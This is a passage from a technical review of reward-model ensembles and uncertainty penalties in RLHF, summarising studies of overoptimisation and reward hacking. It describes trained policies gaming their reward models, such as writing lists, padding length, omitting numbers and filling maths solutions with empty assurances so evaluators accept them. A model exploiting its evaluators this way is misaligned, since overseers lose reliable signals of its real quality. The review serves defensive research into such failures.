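The bound assumes that errors average zero over the responses being searched and that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Measuring the variance doesn't establish the second assumption. If the search adapts to earlier scores, both assumptions must still hold given the search's history. Reinforcement learning can easily violate this requirement, since the policy moves towards responses that the ensemble overrates on average, and Afrin and Shihab don't extend their guarantee to it. The bound can also be loose. In 120 simulated settings with normal errors, average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its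 bound, and average quality loss never exceeded 12% of its bound.

#### What the audits found

Afrin and Shihab then measured real reward models against a held-out reward model. An ensemble of four models from three families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. With n = 32, going from one model to four reduced the overstatement in scores by 33% for one response generator and 46% for another, but reduced the loss of quality in the chosen responses by only 10% and 16%. The single model was always the same one, so these reductions may partly reflect which models were added rather than how many.

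A second audit fixed that by testing all 31 combinations of five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. Selecting answers by the mean score of all five reward models gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single models did on average. Perfect selection would have given one for 36.7%, so ensembling achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

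#### Why a noisy outside judge misleads

Measuring shared error requires an estimate of true quality, and that estimate also has errors. Suppose an outside judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise with variance τ². If we measure each ensemble member's error by subtracting the judge's score from the member's score, every measured error includes the same noise. The noise then looks exactly like an error that all members share, while their disagreement stays the same.

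Four members with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent models. If τ² = 1, each member's apparent variance is 2 and each pair's apparent covariance is 1.5, so the apparent correlation is 0.75 and the ensemble seems to be worth only 1.2 independent models. The figure of 1.5 from the first audit could be too low for this reason. But a judge that makes the same mistakes as the members has the opposite effect, because the subtraction hides the shared error.

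Two outside judges can solve the first problem. Afrin and Shihab measure the ensemble members' errors against each judge separately, then take the covariance between the two sets of errors, which cancels the judges' noise. In a simulation where the true variance of the average error was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one noisy judge and 0.623 with two. The method works only if the judges' errors are unrelated, which is hard to establish. The two real judges they tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts.

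They also derived a guarantee that doesn't assume normal tails. On GSM8K, with 80 pairs of answers to estimate the variance, it was too loose to be useful in all 855 cases they checked. Estimating the variance precisely enough would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

### Twenty-five reward models that look alike

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran what is still the best direct experiment on where shared errors come from. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

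The largest reward models trained to judge summaries of Reddit posts had similar accuracy on held-out data, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they made the same choice only 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% if they didn't.

The researchers also had other members of the 25 score the summaries that one model had picked:

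| Scored by | Random summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that picked it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

The apparent gain shrank by 24% when scored by models with different pretraining, but by only 11% when scored by models with the same pretraining. So an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed misses more than half of the overstatement that different pretraining exposes. The remaining 1.68 may not all be real improvement either, because it includes any errors common to all 25 models.

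Eisenstein and colleagues next built ensembles of five reward models and used each ensemble's mean score to choose the best of n responses. They counted a win when a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen response above an ordinary one from the starting policy.

| Reward, using the largest models | Summaries, n = 64 | Assistant's replies, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
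| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Reinforcement learning produced larger differences. With the smallest reward models, the researchers lowered the KL penalty for the assistant from 0.05 to 0.025. The larger model's score for the resulting policy fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the pretraining ensemble. Using ensemble members with different pretraining prevented most of the drop.

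The T5 model that judged these results was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on that data. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles to single models, although the two kinds of ensemble didn't differ significantly on the assistant's replies with best-of-n. It detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the T5 model did, as one would expect if the T5 model shared some of the ensembles' errors.

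### Exploits that fool every member

Even the pretraining ensembles had blind spots. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that policies acquired because every member rewarded them:

- The assistant put about half of its replies in list form, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- The summariser of Reddit posts doubled the length of its summaries.
- It also copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
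- A news summariser trained for factual accuracy wrote much shorter summaries.
- The news summaries left out numbers.

Some of these habits come from the preference data. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and the policy exaggerated that preference. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the reward models don't seem to have learned from raters to score lists highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction once a policy moves far from the training data. All five members had the same architecture and were pretrained on text from the same collection, which may be why they extrapolated alike.

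Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat each member of such an ensemble as a random draw from a training process whose average reward model is $\bar r$. In their analysis, as the number of members $J$ grows, the true reward of the best policy under the ensemble's mean approaches the true reward of the best policy under $\bar r$, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{J}$. Averaging therefore solves the problem if $\bar r$ equals the true reward, but if every training run overrates lists, the ensemble converges on a reward that overrates them too.

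Convergence may also be slow. The proof assumes bounded scores, and its worst-case constant grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. If scores lie between −3 and 3, the constant can reach about 400 at λ = 1 and about 330,000 at λ = 0.5.

#### Four evaluators from different developers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a more varied ensemble. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K without giving it the answers. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked whether a solution's answer was correct. When the policy evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%. After much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions were filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

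They then averaged the scores of four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training as the reward continued to rise. The policy had found solution templates that most of the evaluators accepted. The evaluators were general language models answering a question, not reward models trained on comparisons, and one of them, the policy, changed during training. Still, they shared an exploitable error even though different developers had pretrained them.

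### Are models from different developers independent?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured error correlation directly. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for $J_{\text{eff}}$, the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6. On pairs of responses from RewardBench, a task closer to reward modelling, the nine were worth 2.0. By a rough estimate, ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, so ambiguous items don't explain all of the models' shortfall.

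In this study, the majority was wrong more often when the judges disagreed (37% of items) than when they were unanimous (9%). But if the judges' errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items. About a tenth of the panel's mistakes were on unanimous items, so disagreement could not flag them.

Choosing judges from different families made little difference. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. The gap was wider on RewardBench, at 0.11. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models agreed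 more when they shared a developer or architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they were unrelated, so better ensemble members may make more similar errors.

The average correlation between reward models' errors can understate the risk that all the models make the same error. For example, three models might each overrate half of all responses, with the errors of every pair uncorrelated. If the errors are fully independent, all three models overrate the same response one time in eight. But the errors are also uncorrelated in pairs if either exactly one model or all three overrate each response, with the four possible patterns equally likely. In that case, all three overrate the same response one time in four. If instead either none or exactly two overrate each response, again with the four patterns equally likely, the pairs are still uncorrelated but all three never overrate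 the same response.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all members of an ensemble fail together. In a maths test, 67 language models all failed on the same 5.2% of problems, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems out of 330, and a mistake in the answer key would look just like a failure shared by all 67. But underestimating shared failures matters for reward ensembles, because optimisation favours responses that every member overrates.

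### Making errors less shared

The ensemble that needs the least compute adds several heads to one network, which also gives its members the least room to differ. Ahmed and colleagues found that three heads protected a policy from overoptimisation about as well as three separate reward models, after one pass through the training data instead of three per model. But their gold reward model was a larger version of the same OPT language model, so the test could easily have missed errors common to all OPT models.

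Adapters need slightly more compute than heads, but they let each member change the network's internal features. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work found them more effective than heads against reward hacking. However, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) reports that adapters alone do poorly on a network that has never learned to predict rewards. Training the shared network on rewards first would address that, but it probably makes the members more alike. Zhai and colleagues use an extra loss term to make the adapters differ more. This adds little compute, but it can't supply information that the shared network lacks.

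Separate pretraining is the best supported approach and by far the most expensive. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, the largest with three billion parameters. A developer who wants a larger ensemble of this kind has to pay for several complete pretraining runs.

Using existing models from different developers avoids that expense, but each response then needs a full pass through every member. Such an ensemble should expose at least some errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. These differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Members of an ensemble of both would disagree because of such a bias, whereas an ensemble of Llama models would probably hide it.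 Kohli's correlations suggest that models from different developers would still share many other errors.

If every ensemble member trains on the same faulty comparisons, none of these methods corrects the fault. With 25% label noise, for instance, best-of-n still overoptimised an ensemble's mean score in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Members might share fewer of these errors if their comparisons came from different raters or were collected under different instructions. This would require either more labels or less data per member, and Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment did not test it, because all the reward models for a given task learned from the same data.

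A small number of trusted answers may help more than another ensemble member. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and included the correct answer in its instructions for some of the training problems. With answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the long training run, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

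## Does penalising uncertain scores stop exploitation?

Disagreement can't expose an error that every member of an ensemble shares, but many errors belong to only one or two members. A policy can learn to avoid those if disagreement lowers its reward. Developers mostly use one of three rules to turn the members' scores into a single reward:

- Take the mean.
- Take the lowest score.
- Take the mean and subtract c times the variance of the scores, where c sets the price of uncertainty. (Some researchers use the standard deviation instead.)

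With three members and three candidate responses, each rule can make a different choice:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.25 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3, 6, 6 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |

The mean selects A, the lowest score selects B, and the variance penalty selects C. With c = 1, the penalty would select B too. Whether caution helps depends on which member is wrong about A. If A's true quality is 2, both cautious rules have avoided a badly overrated response. If it is 8, they have rejected the best response because one member was faulty.

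The lowest-score rule also needs the ensemble's members to score on a common scale, which training on comparisons doesn't provide. If one member's scores are all 10 points below the others', the rule always picks that member's score, and the ensemble behaves like that one model. As Afrin and Shihab point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, each rule responds to different patterns of error, so the mean isn't automatically the right choice either.

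### Five small reward models against a gold model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared the three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with open models and one addition, noisy labels:

1. Fine-tune a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on 10,000 demonstrations. This is the starting policy.
2. Have it write two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and label the better one using a gold reward model with seven billion parameters.
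3. In some experiments, flip 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.
4. Train five reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed.
5. Optimise against them, by best-of-n up to n = 12,500 or by reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps, and track the gold score.

In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the single-model average by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. There was no overoptimisation with the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty, but there was with averaging the scores when labels were noisy.

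A percentage gain in a gold score depends on where the scale's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. This table shows how often the gold model preferred the ensemble's response to a single reward model's, with noisy labels:

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
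| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With best-of-n, averaging alone gave most of the benefit. The penalty mattered more with reinforcement learning, where it added 7 to 8 points. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy towards whatever a single member overrates. In the runs with noisy labels, disagreement between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean and about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty.

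Neither cautious rule completely prevented overoptimisation in reinforcement learning on its own, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to either one did, with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered its final gold score. This is the best evidence that an uncertainty penalty does something that a stronger KL penalty can't. If it only limited how far the policy moved, a single model with the right KL penalty should have done equally well.

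The results held with 35% label noise and in a run of 10,000 steps with the small KL penalty. An ensemble of four members did about as well as one of five, while an ensemble of three did noticeably worse. Varying c within a reasonable range made little difference.

The sample answers are less reassuring. When the prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a shorter and more varied answer, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is actually south and much closer. Five small models with the same pretraining could easily all fail to detect a made-up distance.

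### Why shared errors didn't spoil the result

The experiment contains a lot of the kind of error that ensembles can fix. The flipped labels are random, so they don't teach the reward models a consistent preference, and their effect on each model depends partly on its seed. Human mistakes often have a pattern, like the crowdworkers' preference for web links that didn't work, and neither cautious rule corrects a preference that all five ensemble members learn.

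The finding is also limited to the range that Coste and colleagues searched. At n = 12,500 the KL divergence is only 8.4, and no policy in the study was trained specifically to find responses that all five members overrate. Even when the gold score doesn't fall, shared errors can keep it lower than it would otherwise be. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues' policies learned to write lists because every ensemble member rewarded lists.

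A variance penalty can cause an answer that every ensemble member overrates to rank above a better one. Suppose five members score a good but unusual answer 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and all score a piece of fluent nonsense at almost exactly 7. The good answer has the higher mean, 8 against 7. With c = 0.5, the good answer's variance of 8 reduces its score to 4, while the nonsense stays at about 7 and ranks first.

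### What each rule assumes

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) that all three rules are versions of one formula. They treat the reward for a response as a probability distribution, which an ensemble's scores approximate. They then imagine an adversary who shifts the distribution towards low rewards, but pays λ for each unit of KL divergence from the original. The adversary's best move leaves the policy with a reward of

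$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

This is an average in which low scores count for more. When λ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the formula gives the mean. When λ is close to zero, the adversary can do as it likes and the formula gives the lowest score. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the formula becomes

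$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{v}{2\lambda}$$

which is the variance penalty with c = 1/(2λ). So the mean assumes that uncertainty doesn't matter, the lowest score assumes that the most pessimistic member may be right about everything, and the variance penalty assumes a bell curve.

An ensemble that has split into camps is nothing like a bell curve. Here is response A again, with its scores of 8, 8 and 2:

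| λ | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | −34 |

No member scored A below 2, so the ensemble's scores don't justify a reward of −34. Hahami and colleagues give a similar example with ten members, in which eight give a response high scores and two give it low scores.

For simplicity, they set λ equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty, though they note the two could differ. With the KL penalty of 0.01 from the earlier experiments, c would then be 50. Coste and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.5, at least a hundred times smaller. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning c by hand may compensate for poor calibration.

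The penalty formula requires the variance of the true reward around the ensemble's mean, and disagreement between members is a poor substitute. For five equally accurate members, using disagreement makes the penalty four times as large as it should be if their errors are uncorrelated, and less than half as large as it should be if the correlation is 0.6. Tuning the coefficient c can correct this only if the ratio is the same for every response. If the ratio varies, optimising the policy favours responses for which disagreement understates the error. With only five members, the estimate of the variance is also typically off by about 71%, even if the members are independent draws.

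The mathematics does not require pessimism either. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula from a Bayesian starting point with no adversary, and it raises the reward of uncertain responses by v/(2λ) instead of lowering it. Pessimism makes sense when one expects optimisation to favour overrated responses.

### Getting uncertainty from one network

Training and running several reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate uncertainty from one. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called a Laplace approximation. Many slightly different settings of a network's weights would fit the comparisons almost equally well, and the method describes these settings by a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The distribution is wide in directions that the data hardly constrain, so a response's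 score has a high variance if it depends on those directions.

They applied the Laplace method to the adapters of a 70-million-parameter reward model, in an experiment modelled on Coste and colleagues' that used best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. Without a penalty, the single model's gold score fell at large n. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the reward improved the gold score considerably. The mean of an ordinary ensemble also did much better than the single model, and an ensemble with a Laplace penalty did best of all. The method therefore seems to complement an ensemble more than replace it. The results section covers only best-of-n, although the conclusion also reports a benefit in reinforcement learning.

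Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use only the last layer's activity e. The uncertainty is

$$u = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}$$

where M adds up the activity for all the training responses and b is a constant. Suppose the last layer has two features, and 99 training responses each had a value of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. With a small constant that keeps M invertible (here 1), M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new response that uses only the first feature gets an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one that uses only the second gets b.

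The test used reward models with seven billion parameters and a gold model with 13 billion. The uncertainty rose during reinforcement learning as the reward model's scores diverged from the gold scores. Disagreement among three models with three billion parameters each, similar in total size to one of the larger reward models, tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries of Reddit posts. Using five of these smaller models instead of three didn't help.

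Subtracting u from each score applies the worst case to each response separately, which Zhang and colleagues argue is too pessimistic. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often, one with a value of 1 on an uncertain feature and the other with −1, and the feature's true weight could be anywhere between −1 and 1. Penalising each response separately lowers both scores by 1. But no single weight can lower both scores, since a weight that lowers one raises the other by the same amount. Their method, AdvPO, therefore searches for the single set of weights that is worst for the policy's responses on average. It also includes good reference answers in the objective, which give the policy a safe direction to move in.

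For the final comparison they trained reward models on human preferences and judged the policies' responses with a combination of GPT-4 and human labelling. These are win and loss rates, with ties making up most of the rest:

| Comparison | Assistant's replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty against no penalty | 33.5% to 27.0% | 50% to 30% |
| Last-layer penalty against a three-model ensemble's penalty | 39.5% to 31.0% | 64% to 26% |
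| AdvPO against last-layer penalty | 36.0% to 24.5% | 67% to 30% |
| AdvPO against no penalty | 31.0% to 20.0% | 75% to 18% |
| AdvPO against no penalty, both with reference answers | 35.5% to 25.0% | 55% to 39% |

On summaries, AdvPO's lead over ordinary training shrinks from 57 points to 16 when ordinary training also uses the reference answers, so most of it seems to come from the references. The ensemble in the second row was also at a disadvantage, because its members were less than half the size of the other reward model and probably gave worse scores to begin with.

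### When caution means staying put

A policy that never changes can't exploit anything, so a penalty can look safe simply because it prevents learning. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, illustrate the risk. They leave the reward alone and multiply the KL penalty by the uncertainty σ of each response:

$$r - \lambda\,\sigma \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

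Doubling a response's probability adds a penalty of 0.69λ if σ = 1 and 2.8λ if σ = 4. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that a simplified version of this rule makes the trained policy less likely to end up worse than its starting point, compared with training that ignores uncertainty. The proof assumes that the errors are independent across responses and average zero, which rules out systematic overrating. It also sets a tighter limit on how far the policy trained with the rule can move from its starting point.

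In their experiment, ten reward heads on one frozen network supplied the scores and the uncertainty. They trained 40 small GPT-2 policies with the new rule and another set with ordinary reinforcement learning, adjusting λ so that both sets moved equally far in KL divergence. A larger reward model then scored the results:

| Policy | Average score | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.19 | 0.002 |
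| Uncertainty-weighted penalty | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The cautious policies varied less, but they kept only a fifth of the improvement. If the scores are roughly normal, caution also made harm more likely, with about 39% of the cautious policies ending up below the starting average, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The worst cases were milder, though. The bottom 5% of cautious policies scored below about 0.04, against −0.06 with ordinary training. That could be a good trade where a single bad policy would be very damaging.

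In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) use a reward model with five heads, each of which outputs a score and a standard deviation. The reward combines the score from the most confident head with the lowest score from any head, because they found that training on the lowest score alone is too conservative. They trained Llama 3 8B on this reward and compared it with training on the most confident head's score alone, using 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. After 800 steps, accuracy was 2.42% higher with 40% of the weight on the most confident head, and 2.03% higher with 60%. The benchmarks test whether training damaged the model's abilities, so they give only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

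Yan and colleagues also replaced the rewards with random numbers. Performance fell most when the policy trained on a single random reward, less when it trained on the lowest of five, and least when the reward was constant. They attribute this to the minimum narrowing the range of rewards, which keeps the policy close to where it started. The lowest of five normally distributed random numbers has a standard deviation about a third smaller than that of a single one, and shrinking every reward by a third has the same effect on the best policy as making the KL penalty 1.5 times as strong. Some of the method's stability may therefore be unrelated to detecting errors.

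#### Results from 2026

The newest results are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in grid worlds. The method shrinks the reward when ensemble members disagree (epistemic uncertainty) or when human raters disagree (aleatoric uncertainty).

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that training a policy more cautiously can increase later reward hacking. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on a fixed set of preferences, using one of three constraint strengths to keep it close to its starting point. They then optimised each version against the mean of three small reward models. Their measure of hacking rose with the strength of the constraint, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. But three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and for most of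 training the gap between learned and true reward had the opposite sign from the one hacking would produce. The experiment also constrained the policy without penalising uncertain scores, so it provides little evidence about the rules above.

The most informative new experiment is in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026). They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal activity on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score. They criticise an earlier method that constrains the whole distribution of chosen responses, because it penalises unfamiliar responses whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

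They trained the predictor only on GSM8K's school maths problems and used Llama 3.2 3B to write up to 512 answers to each question. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answer at n = 512:

| Chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

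On GSM8K, the penalty recovered all the accuracy the reward model had lost since its peak of 79.3% at a smaller n. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model's score and taking the most typical answer worked best. The penalty helped there by overriding a reward model that had become worse than useless, which doesn't require identifying which scores were wrong. A rule that prefers typical answers works well when the policy's typical answer is right, but it tends to reject right answers that the policy rarely gives.
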